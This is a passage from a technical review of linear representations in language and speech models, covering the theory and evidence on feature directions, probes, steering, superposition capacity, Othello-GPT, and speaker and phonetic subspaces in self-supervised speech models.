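$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}).$$

The log-odds between the two words are therefore exactly linear in the hidden state. For example, if $h=(2,1)$ and the output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is $(1,1)$, the log-odds are 3, which makes "queen" about 20 times as probable as "king". Adding $(1,0)$ to the hidden state raises the log-odds by 1 for any $h$.

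A network with random weights has the same property, as long as it ends in a softmax, so the equation alone is not evidence that the model has a direction for gender. The model has such a direction only if the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between those for "woman" and "man", and the softmax does not guarantee this.

### From pairs of words to concepts

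Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, treat a concept such as male/female as something that can change while everything else in the output stays the same, which gives pairs like "king" and "queen". They show that if the difference between output vectors is a positive multiple of one vector $\gamma_W$ for every such pair, then by the equation above, the log-odds within every pair are a positive multiple of $h\cdot\gamma_W$. One linear probe therefore recovers the concept from the hidden state for all the pairs.

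Changing the concept takes a second vector, $\lambda_W$, that satisfies

$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W>0,\qquad \lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z=0$$

for every other concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. Adding $\lambda_W$ to the hidden state shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves those of "King" against "king" alone. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English/French and English/Russian do not, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

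How does one get from the reading vector to the writing vector? Ordinary geometry won't do, because training does not settle it. One can multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and compensate in the hidden states, and every prediction stays the same while the angles between output vectors change. Park and colleagues therefore look for a notion of angle under which separable concepts come out perpendicular. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

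$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\gamma',\qquad \lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\gamma_W,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. They call this a causal inner product. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without claiming a principle for the choice.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from BATS, four were language pairs and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the difference between the two held-out words aligned with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a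 thing and its parts.

The direction estimated from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male/female direction did not. Adding growing multiples of the gender vector to the hidden state after "Long live the" changed the most probable next word from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

Some of this success follows from algebra, because adding any vector with a positive inner product with $u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". The results are still informative because a vector averaged over many pairs has this property, hardly changes capitalisation, and raises "queen" above the whole vocabulary, not just "king". The held-out alignment is stronger evidence because it doesn't follow from a theorem. It covers single-token words and concepts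 with natural opposites, which leaves out features such as truthfulness or sycophancy.

### Why the pairs might line up

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the alignment by how models learn. They assume that text comes from hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of them (the word will refer to royalty) and leaves others open (the ruler's gender). The next token then determines all the concepts. They derive linearity from this setup in two ways.

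One derivation concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the output vectors of two tokens that differ only in that concept, where $c$ stands for the values of all the other concepts. Suppose the log-odds of the concept have the same value $\kappa$ in every such context and for every $c$. For any two pairs, $h\cdot\Delta_c=h\cdot\Delta_{c'}=\kappa$, so

$$h\cdot(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'})=0.$$

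The two differences are then identical in every direction that these contexts can detect. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but concepts in language are not. Independence would require the odds of a masculine word to be the same after a sentence about monarchs as after one about nurses. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent, and for dependent concepts they prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

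Their main argument therefore uses contexts that settle the concept. After a context that makes the ruler female, "king" should have a probability close to zero. Under softmax a probability reaches zero only if the difference in scores becomes infinite, so training goes on stretching the difference vectors. If $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the hidden states of contexts that settle the concept one way or the other, each pair contributes a loss of

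$$\exp(-\Delta_c\cdot w_1)+\exp(\Delta_c\cdot w_0).$$

Every pair has the same loss, with the same $w_1$ and $w_0$. Wherever it starts, gradient descent on such a loss converges to the direction that separates $w_1$ from $w_0$ with the widest margin. The cosine between the differences for any two pairs therefore tends to 1. If the hidden states train along with the output vectors, and all of them start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between $w_1$ and $w_0$ also ends up pointing in that direction.

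This proof covers two contexts and one concept, which is a small part of next-token prediction. Simulations suggest that the tendency is more general. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies, and the difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. They also took the average difference between LLaMA-2's representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, and compared it with the word-based directions of Park and colleagues. This average difference aligned better with the matching directions than with the others, though much less closely than in the simulations.

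The simulations show that linear representations arise when data is generated from binary concepts, but they cannot show that text is generated this way. The model also assumes that a token reveals the value of every concept. This is false for a word like "king", which can mean a monarch or a playing card.

### Are unrelated concepts orthogonal?

Both groups also report that unrelated concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, and take this as a sign that the geometry reflects meaning. Park's *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extended the claim to categories without natural opposites, such as "is an animal". It tested this in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In that theory, the vector that takes "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

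The problem, as with superposition, is that random vectors are nearly perpendicular too. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions, so 95% of random pairs lie within four degrees of a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* used the code from the study of hierarchies to test how much of the reported geometry this could explain. Five nonsense categories, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same perpendicular pattern as the animals. Animal categories also gave this pattern when a random, untrained matrix replaced the model's output vectors.

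The method worsens the problem because it multiplies by the inverse covariance, which spreads the output vectors as evenly as possible over all directions. In a toy case with six tokens and six dimensions, this makes the vectors exactly perpendicular. If we then call three of the tokens "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and divide the bleggs further, every predicted relation between these invented categories holds.

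In the post's third test, words for joy scored around zero along the direction for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have negative scores. This is the weakest of the three tests, since words for joy and sadness have much in common and their vectors may not need to point in opposite directions. The other two tests, which used nonsense categories and the untrained matrix, are enough to support the post's argument. Jiang and colleagues' own simulations also support it, since concepts came out nearly perpendicular whether or not they were statistically dependent.

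Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that a model has organised its concepts. The alignment of held-out word pairs is stronger evidence, because random directions almost never line up, so "queen" minus "king" should not line up with "woman" minus "man" by accident. Exceptions to orthogonality are also more informative than orthogonality itself. In LLaMA-2, the directions for verb relations overlapped with one another, and those for capitalisation overlapped with those for language pairs whose spelling conventions differ.

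Even a cosine far from zero needs careful interpretation. Yao and colleagues argue that if rewriting a network changes a quantity but not the network's outputs, that quantity is a property of how the network is written down, not of the model. For example, attention compares query and key vectors by their inner product, so multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the keys can change the angles among the queries without changing the outputs. Those angles therefore carry no information about the model. This rewriting leaves the residual stream untouched, so angles there may still be meaningful.

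A better control is to shuffle the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Guo and colleagues measured how well embeddings aligned with attributes such as gender, age and occupation, both with the real pairings and with the attributes randomly reassigned. The real pairings aligned significantly better. Such a test can show that an embedding has more linear structure than chance would produce, but not that its structure is entirely linear.

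### From the last layer to the middle ones

The theorems of Park and Jiang apply only to the last layer, whose hidden state is multiplied by the output vectors. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Most linear tools are used on those layers, though, and so far the evidence for linear encoding is better there. Lee and colleagues survey this evidence. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. Probes for the location of places and the dates of events stop improving about halfway through the network. In one 28-layer model, a study of six behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, found that probing and steering were both most effective at layer 15. The non-linear cases in the survey, such as numbers on a spiral, come most often from the last layer, where the theorems do apply.

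*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) traces a separate argument for the middle layers to work on superposition by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the hidden state. If a feature has its own direction, the neuron can extract it in that one step, whereas a feature in some other format would take several. Training might therefore favour directions. This is a reason to expect linear features wherever a later layer uses them, but Lee and colleagues rightly regard it as speculative, and it does not explain why the middle layers should do better than the final ones.

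One possible explanation is that the last hidden state only has to rank candidates for the next token, while the middle layers carry information that may matter many tokens later, such as whether a review is favourable. A sentiment probe at the last layer would then be testing for information the model had already used. The theory would still be right about the last layer, because it predicts linear structure there in the choice between words, which most probes don't measure. As far as the survey shows, nobody has tested this explanation properly, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

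### Othello-GPT and the choice of feature

The best-known result for intermediate layers concerns Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves from Othello games, without ever giving it the board or the rules. In Othello, two players, black and white, place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can turn the opponent's discs over to the player's own colour. Tracking which discs are where would help the model predict legal moves well.

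Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to look for the board in the model's hidden states. Probes that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached 99% accuracy at a middle layer. According to Lee and colleagues, probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75%, which on its own might suggest that the model stored the board in a non-linear form.

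The two descriptions differ only in whose turn it is. Write $c=+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, $t=+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ otherwise, and $m=+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Then

$$c=m\,t.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can compute their product. If all four combinations are equally common, $c$ is uncorrelated with both. A model that stored $m$ and $t$ on two separate directions would therefore pass a linear test for ownership and fail one for colour, although it held the information needed for both. The scores of 62–75% are compatible with total failure on colour if the probes also had to recognise empty squares. Over a full game, a little under half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

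If defenders of the linear hypothesis can switch to another feature whenever a probe fails, no failed probe can refute it. The claim that "the model represents the board linearly, under some description" is therefore close to unfalsifiable, and the weak form of the hypothesis allows the same switch.

The claim about "mine" and "yours" concerns a feature that follows from the rules of the game and could be defined before anyone fitted a probe. Even without probe results, there is reason to expect the network to encode this feature, because the legal moves depend on who owns each disc and the same network has to predict moves for both players. The claim could also easily have failed when tested on new games. A probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred hidden states, but the labelling will carry over to new games only if it matches something in those states.

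It is legitimate to redefine the feature from a disc's colour to whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", but the original claim that the model represents colour linearly at that layer is still false. Someone who needs a disc's colour can still get it with linear tools by fitting one probe for black's turns and another for white's, but has to know that turns matter. There are two obvious ways to describe a disc in Othello, but there may be dozens for a feature such as honesty, and a study that tries many and reports the one that worked has weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues also altered the hidden states along the directions for "mine" and "yours", and found that this simple vector arithmetic could control the model's behaviour. This is evidence that the model uses those directions, which accurate probes alone would not show.

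### Relations between entities

Facts offer another test of linearity in the middle layers. Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's route from a subject to an object, for instance from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" for the relation "plays", amounts to a single linear map. They take the hidden state $s$ of the subject at an intermediate layer and approximate the later hidden state that leads to the object:

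$$o\approx W_r\,s+b_r.$$

The matrix $W_r$ is the average of the model's Jacobian over a few examples of the relation. The Jacobian records how much each number in the later state changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. If the model's computation were one linear map with an offset, the Jacobian would be the same for every subject and averaging would lose nothing. The more the Jacobian varies between subjects, the worse the average will do on new ones.

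The approximation works well for some relations, such as a country and its capital, but fails for others, such as a company and its chief executive, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found, in Lee and colleagues' summary, that linear maps tend to emerge when the subject and object often occur together in the training data, but not when they rarely do. This is one of the few results that predict when linearity will hold, but it is a correlation, and frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways.

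McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, found that a linear map also carries over better to facts that the model retrieves accurately, and between entities with similar meanings. The second finding is a problem for the linear view, because a map that captured a relation should work equally well for any subject. A map that works best near the examples it came from looks more like a tangent to a curve, which becomes less accurate further from the point where it touches.

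Linear maps do well on hierarchies. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, fitting a separate map for each domain and each step up the hierarchy. They kept only facts that the model could already answer and tested the maps on branches not used for fitting. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Inverting a map turns the name of a parent such as "Japan" into a direction among the hidden states of its children, so the method can produce a direction for a parent absent from the fitting data.

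In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-scoring direction belonged to the correct parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of places and 93% of organisations. A linear classifier was correct for 36%, 55% and 72%, even though it had been trained on some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues then subtracted the direction for the true parent and added one for another parent, to see whether a model would favour Germany over France when completing "Paris is part of". These swaps worked in 35–67% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the domain.

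Reading the information worked much better than changing it in Qwen3 14B, the largest model they tested. On the examples that all four models could answer, the maps found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but swaps succeeded for only 12%. The hierarchical information also took up 150–250 dimensions, out of a few thousand, and different domains used different subspaces. This is linear in the sense that the information lies in subspaces, but it is far from having one direction per concept that works in every domain. The hierarchy was, however, arranged similarly within each domain's subspace.

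### How many features fit

If models do use a direction for every feature, a hidden state needs room for a very large number of them. Superposition is the usual answer, and Garg and colleagues have worked out how far it can go. They separate two claims that most papers run together. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i,$$

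where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength to within a small error:

$$|b_i\cdot h-z_i|<\varepsilon.$$

Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ are active at once, with strengths between $-1$ and 1. If any method of decoding is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing show that around $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to encode the features. If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that around $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary. For a million features of which 10 are active, ignoring constants, about 115 dimensions are enough with unrestricted decoding, while linear decoding needs at least about 500, and about 1,380 are enough.

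The square has a simple source. Substituting the sum into the probe gives

$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j),$$

and the second term is interference from the other features. In the worst case the contributions of $k$ active features all have the same sign, so each overlap must be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have overlaps of roughly $\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$ at worst, and keeping that below $\varepsilon/k$ takes $d\approx k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$. A non-linear decoder can do better because it can look for the combination of a few features that best explains the whole state, and so account for the interference instead of merely tolerating it.

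For a fixed $k$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which favors the linear view, but the constants are large. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a 50% chance that a random choice of directions succeeds, the proof's formula gives about 22,700 dimensions for the million features, while LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096. However, the formula provides a guarantee for every possible combination of 10 features. If the overlaps were random, the interference on a typical input in 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the worst of a million probes would be off by only about 0.25. Linear storage on this scale is therefore feasible if occasional errors are acceptable, though this doesn't establish that models actually store features this way. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function to the probe does not significantly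 raise the capacity.

The result also shows that each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but those representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which every feature is readable even though all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, as do all the probe vectors. A feature's probe and representation vectors must coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular, only if all the vectors have a length close to 1.

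Steering relies on linear representation, since adding $a_i$ to the hidden state increases feature $i$ by one unit whether or not any probe can read it. Probing requires accessibility, which takes far more dimensions when many features are active. A model with limited dimensions could therefore hold features that can be changed by adding a vector but that a linear probe cannot read accurately.

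## Linear structure in speech models

A text model receives the same token for "hello" whoever typed it, but the waveform of a spoken "hello" differs from speaker to speaker. A speech model therefore has to find the same sounds in very different voices. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, reasoned that a good representation would separate speaker information from phonetic information, because the two vary independently. If they occupied orthogonal subspaces, projecting out the speaker subspace would leave the phonetic information intact.

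### Finding and collapsing a speaker subspace

Liu and colleagues studied three recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Two used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network picks the true upcoming frame from among false ones, and the third, APC, predicted upcoming frames directly. For each network, they averaged the hidden states for each of 40 speakers in LibriSpeech, a corpus of read English, and for each of 39 phones. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, separately to the speaker averages and the phone averages. This gave them a set of speaker directions and a set of phone directions.

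In the larger CPC model, whose hidden states have 512 dimensions, the absolute cosine between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest phone direction was 0.13 on average and 0.26 at most. PCA was also run on the mean states for every combination of speaker and phone. Of the first 13 directions, ten matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. The strongest ran from vowels to fricatives such as [s], and the two that matched both separated men from women.

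They removed speaker information by projecting out the speaker directions one at a time, which requires speaker labels but no transcripts. They then fitted linear probes to predict speaker and phone from single frames. They also ran an ABX test, which uses two recordings of one sequence of sounds, such as "aba", and one recording of another, such as "apa". An error occurs when a recording of "aba" is closer to "apa" than to the other "aba". The error rates for the larger CPC model were as follows.

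| Test (error, %) | Original states | Speaker's mean subtracted | Speaker subspace collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker probe | 0.45 | 76.07 | 82.30 |
| Phone probe | 25.18 | 25.19 | 25.37 |
| ABX, same speaker | 3.38 | 3.39 | 3.24 |
| ABX, different speakers | 4.11 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Collapsing 40 directions made it very hard for a linear probe to identify the speaker and hardly affected the phone probe. The speaker probe's error was 82.3%, which Liu and colleagues overstate as close to 100%. The probe was still right about seven times as often as a random guess among 40 speakers. Subtracting each speaker's mean (middle column) had most of the same effect, but the projection did better on the ABX test and doesn't need a mean for the new speaker.

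That advantage mostly carried over to speakers whose data was not used to find the subspace. Using directions from 251 other speakers lowered the larger CPC model's across-speaker ABX error on a test set from 4.22% to 4.01%, while subtracting each utterance's mean lowered it to 4.11%. In APC, however, subtracting the mean worked better. Beyond about 50 directions, the speaker error on new voices rose only slowly and the ABX error started to get worse, which suggests that the later directions were specific to the training speakers. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) reports a similar drop in speaker classification for WavLM, a transformer trained much like HuBERT, after a linear correction.

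### Is the separation more than chance?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and Liu and colleagues do not compare their cosines with those expected by chance. In 512 dimensions, we would expect a random direction to have a cosine of about 0.11 with the closest of 39 perpendicular phone directions, and the largest such cosine among 20 random directions to be about 0.15. The corresponding values they measured were 0.13 and 0.26, so the speaker directions are, if anything, slightly more aligned with the phone directions than random ones would be.

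That rules out using the cosines as evidence of a special arrangement, but random vectors are an odd baseline for hidden states, which usually vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. Differences between speakers and differences between phones could easily have shared those few directions. An untrained network is a better baseline because it receives the same audio and can have its variance concentrated in the same way.

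Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, made this comparison. They also replaced the table of cosines with one number, the cumulative residual variance (CRV). To measure how far phone means $Y$ are independent of speaker means $X$, they project out the main directions of $X$ one by one and record how much of the variance in $Y$ remains. If $R(x)$ is the share of $Y$'s variance left after removing just enough directions to account for a share $x$ of $X$'s variance, then

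$$\mathrm{CRV}(Y\setminus X)=\int_0^1 R(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose 80% of the variance among phones lies along one axis and 20% along another, while speakers differ along a single axis. If the speaker axis matches the phones' minor axis, removing it leaves 80% of the phone variance, so the CRV is 0.8. If it matches the major axis, the CRV is 0.2. A table of cosines between the axes would contain one perfect match in both cases, although removing the speaker axis loses four times as much phone variance in the second.

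Mohamed and colleagues applied the measure to CPC and five transformers (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and two versions of WavLM). Speaker and phone means were largely orthogonal in all six. In an untrained CPC network, the first two speaker directions were strongly aligned with the first two phone directions, so training increased the separation. Training made less difference in HuBERT, because an untrained HuBERT network already had fairly high orthogonality in its final layers, though less than the trained transformers. Part of the separation therefore comes from the audio and the architecture.

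Their third baseline, the energy in 40 frequency bands, is less informative than it looks because it has so few dimensions. The differences between 40 speakers' means can span 39 of the 40 dimensions, so removing them all would leave only one dimension for distinguishing phones. In a transformer with 768 dimensions, removing 39 random directions would remove only about 5% of the phone variance.

In each trained model, layers with more orthogonal phone and speaker subspaces also tended to have more accurate phone probes, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 in the transformers. Isotropy, meaning how evenly the phone means spread over the available directions, was a stronger predictor. Mohamed and colleagues measured it by computing the CRV of the phone means with respect to themselves. Its correlation with probe accuracy was 0.69 to 0.90 within trained models and 0.94 across everything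 they tested. Spreading the phones evenly may therefore matter more for reading them than separating them from speaker information. These are correlations across layers, and neighbouring layers resemble one another, so they don't show that either property causes better phone recognition.

Liu and colleagues predicted that independent kinds of information would have orthogonal subspaces, and tone languages can be used to test this. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, the pitch pattern of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, and some tones occur with some phones more often than with others. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, compared tone, phone and speaker subspaces in wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. All the pairs were largely orthogonal.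 Tone and phone subspaces were most orthogonal on Mandarin recordings, less so on Vietnamese and least on Thai. Tones and phones are also most independent in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence between tones and syllable-final consonants was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai.

The three languages fall in the predicted order, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The method alone could also produce this order. If a tone occurs mostly with certain phones, the mean state for that tone over-represents those phones, and its direction tilts towards theirs in any network. Consistent with this, the language of the recordings mattered more than the language of training.

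The same caution applies when the categories are nested. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) reports that the main directions for gender, native-speaker status and speaker identity were highly correlated at layer 10 of a speech recogniser and less so at layer 21, and concludes that the later layer encodes gender and native-speaker status orthogonally to speaker identity. But the mean state for women is a weighted average of the means of individual women. If the means come from the same recordings, the gender direction must lie in the full speaker subspace. A low cosine with the first few speaker directions would then show only that gender is no longer one of the main ways speakers differ.

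### Is a voice a fixed offset?

Speaker means describe a voice's average effect on the hidden state. If a voice had no other effect, every frame would be the sum of a content vector and a speaker vector, and adding one constant vector would turn Anna's speech into Ben's. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 6 of WavLM in *LinearVC*. They matched each frame of one speaker with the most similar frame of another, fitted a map between the two sets, and used a vocoder (a network that produces a waveform) to turn the mapped states into sound. They then tested whether a speaker verification system could distinguish the converted speech from the target speaker's real speech. An error rate of 50% would mean that it could not distinguish them at all.

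Adding a constant vector kept the words intelligible and changed the voice considerably, but the result did not sound much like the target, and the error rate was only 7.7%. Allowing the map to rotate and reflect the hidden states raised the rate to 27.7%, and an unrestricted matrix raised it to 31.8%. On a separate test set, the unrestricted map did about as well in listening tests as two state-of-the-art systems.

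One linear map per pair of speakers is therefore a good description of the change, while one vector is a poor one. The factorised version of the method makes the difference clear. With the content of each frame as a row of $C$ and a matrix $S_k$ for speaker $k$, the hidden states are

$$X_k\approx C\,S_k = C\bar S + C\,\Delta_k,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average speaker's matrix and $\Delta_k$ is the speaker's deviation from it. The deviation multiplies the content, so a voice moves [a] and [s] by different amounts and in different directions. Averaging over frames keeps only the mean movement. A speaker subspace built from means can thus satisfy a linear probe and still miss much of what makes the voice recognisable.

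*SSL-GMMVC* (Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single matrix with a weighted mixture of up to four, so that the map varies with the sound and is curved overall, although each piece is linear. The mixture weights partly followed the division between sonorants (vowels, nasals and the like) and other consonants. With 200 training utterances, the verifier's error rate (higher is better) was less than 1% for a constant shift, 25.9% for one matrix and 27.3% for two or four. The gain from adding matrices is small, and Kamper and colleagues warn that small differences in this measure correspond only roughly to what listeners hear.

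Content takes up few dimensions. Kamper and colleagues kept speech intelligible with a shared content space of 16 dimensions out of 1,024, although they needed about 100 for a good match to the target voice. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, extended the method to new speakers by fitting one linear map from hidden states to content. They also estimated the content space from separate groups of $K$ speakers and found that the angle between the estimates shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, as their theory predicts. The estimated space is therefore stable, but it may still differ from the true content space, because their bound on the distance between the two includes a second term, for structured noise, that does not shrink as speakers are added.

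### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Phonologists describe each phone by features such as voicing, nasality and lip rounding. For example, [b] differs from [p] in voicing, as [d] does from [t]. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether speech models represent a change in one feature as the same vector offset across different pairs of phones, as in the word analogies that popularised linear directions in text.

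The features come from PanPhon, a database that marks each phone as plus, minus or not applicable on 21 features. A quadruplet of phones $(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)$ qualifies if the feature values of $p_1$ minus those of $p_2$ equal those of $p_3$ minus those of $p_4$. For example, [b], [p], [d] and [t] qualify because both pairs differ only in voicing, but the phones in a pair may also differ in several features. TIMIT, a corpus of English sentences with hand-marked phone boundaries, yielded 236 quadruplets, and VoxAngeles, which has recordings of words in 95 other languages, yielded 468. The quadruplets from the two corpora together cover 19 features.

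For each phone in a recording, Choi and colleagues averaged the hidden states of its frames into one vector $r$. An analogy succeeds if

$$\overline{\cos}(r_{b},\,r_{\text{not }b})\;<\;\overline{\cos}(r_{b},\,r_{p}+r_{d}-r_{t})\;<\;\overline{\cos}(r_{b},\,r'_{b}),$$

where the bars denote averages over random samples and $r'_b$ is another recording of [b]. The 99% confidence intervals of the three averages must not overlap. These are the success rates, taking the best layer of each model.

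| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are conventional summaries of the sound spectrum, computed without a trained network. All three models were trained only on English, and 68% of the VoxAngeles analogies contain a phone that the English set lacks. WavLM still scored 93%, but HuBERT fell to 45%, so the structure doesn't always extend to new languages. Choi and colleagues could not isolate why the models differ.

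This test is much easier to pass than the one for word analogies, in which the result has to be closer to the right answer than to every other word. If two recordings of [b] had an average cosine of 0.8, and [b] and a random other phone had 0.2, an analogy would pass with a cosine of 0.25. Because the random phones include vowels, which are very unlike [b], the vector for [p] alone would probably pass. A success therefore doesn't show that adding the voicing step brought the result any closer to [b] than [p] already was.

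The baselines also depend on when the phone is cut out of the recording. The table's scores come from computing features for the whole recording and then cutting out the phone. When Choi and colleagues cut the audio first, MFCC rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles, beating wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets and HuBERT on VoxAngeles. They suspect the change comes from how the loudness of the spectrum is normalised. With either order, some of the analogies already hold in the acoustics, and only WavLM clearly beats the better baseline on both datasets.

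A second test checked whether differences such as [b] minus [p] and [d] minus [t] resembled one another more than mismatched differences did. The speech models again scored higher than the spectral features, but their best layers were usually in the middle, whereas HuBERT and WavLM had peaked at the end in the first test. The layer with the clearest linear structure therefore depends on how that structure is measured.

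The step from voiceless to voiced varies between pairs of phones. Choi and colleagues computed an overall voicing vector from the means of all voiced and all voiceless consonants, and similar vectors for seven other features. The vector from a single pair of phones typically had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the overall one, an angle of about 60 degrees. A few hundred samples from varied phones bring the cosine close to 1, so too little data does not explain the difference. The step between a pair like [d] and [t] is partly voicing and partly specific to that pair. The equation in the paper's title is a fair summary of an average tendency, as "king" minus "queen" is for words.

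The overall vectors are still useful for identifying phones. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scores every frame of WavLM along such vectors and places boundaries where the scores change abruptly. The method needs less than a minute of transcribed speech. With TIMIT as training data, it scored lower on TIMIT than a fully fine-tuned network (80.0 against 89.6 on a measure where 100 is ideal), but higher on average on seven other datasets (72.0 against 69.2), which include accented speech, disordered speech and other languages. The boundary detector also uses a spectrogram, so these results don't depend on the vectors alone, but vectors that merely fitted the quirks of TIMIT would probably not have done so well on the other datasets.

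### Turning edited states back into sound

If voicing is a direction, moving further along it should produce more voicing. Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder to reconstruct speech from WavLM's last layer. They then added $\lambda v$ to the frames of one phone and measured the resulting sound. Here $v$ is the vector for a feature and $\lambda$ is a random number between $-5$ and 5. For vowel height, they measured the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which falls as the tongue rises. For voicing, they measured the average frequency of the spectrum, which falls when the vocal folds vibrate.

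All eight features changed the sound in the direction phonetics predicts, on both datasets. For example, adding the rounding vector to [i] lowered its formants, as lip rounding does, although English has no rounded version of [i]. Adding the voicing vector to [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier, eventually before the lips opened.

The changes were monotonic, meaning that adding more of the vector increased the effect, but they were often not proportional to $\lambda$, and some levelled off. Adding the sonorant vector to a sound that was already sonorant had little effect, voiced consonants barely became more voiced, and sounds without hissing noise likewise changed little at their end of the scale. This is expected of speech, since vocal folds that are already vibrating cannot be made to vibrate more. But hidden states can move along a straight line indefinitely, so the limit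 must come from elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the vocoder, which has learned to produce natural speech and may pull unnatural states back towards it.

Choi and colleagues checked the vocoder's role in two ways. First, they used it to reconstruct unedited states, and the acoustic measurements hardly changed. Second, they repeated the experiment with MFCC vectors and a vocoder trained for them, and scaling the vectors had little or no effect on the sound. A vocoder therefore cannot create the effect from just any representation. Neither check covers how the original vocoder handles a WavLM state shifted by five times the normal step, and the experiments used only one vocoder design.

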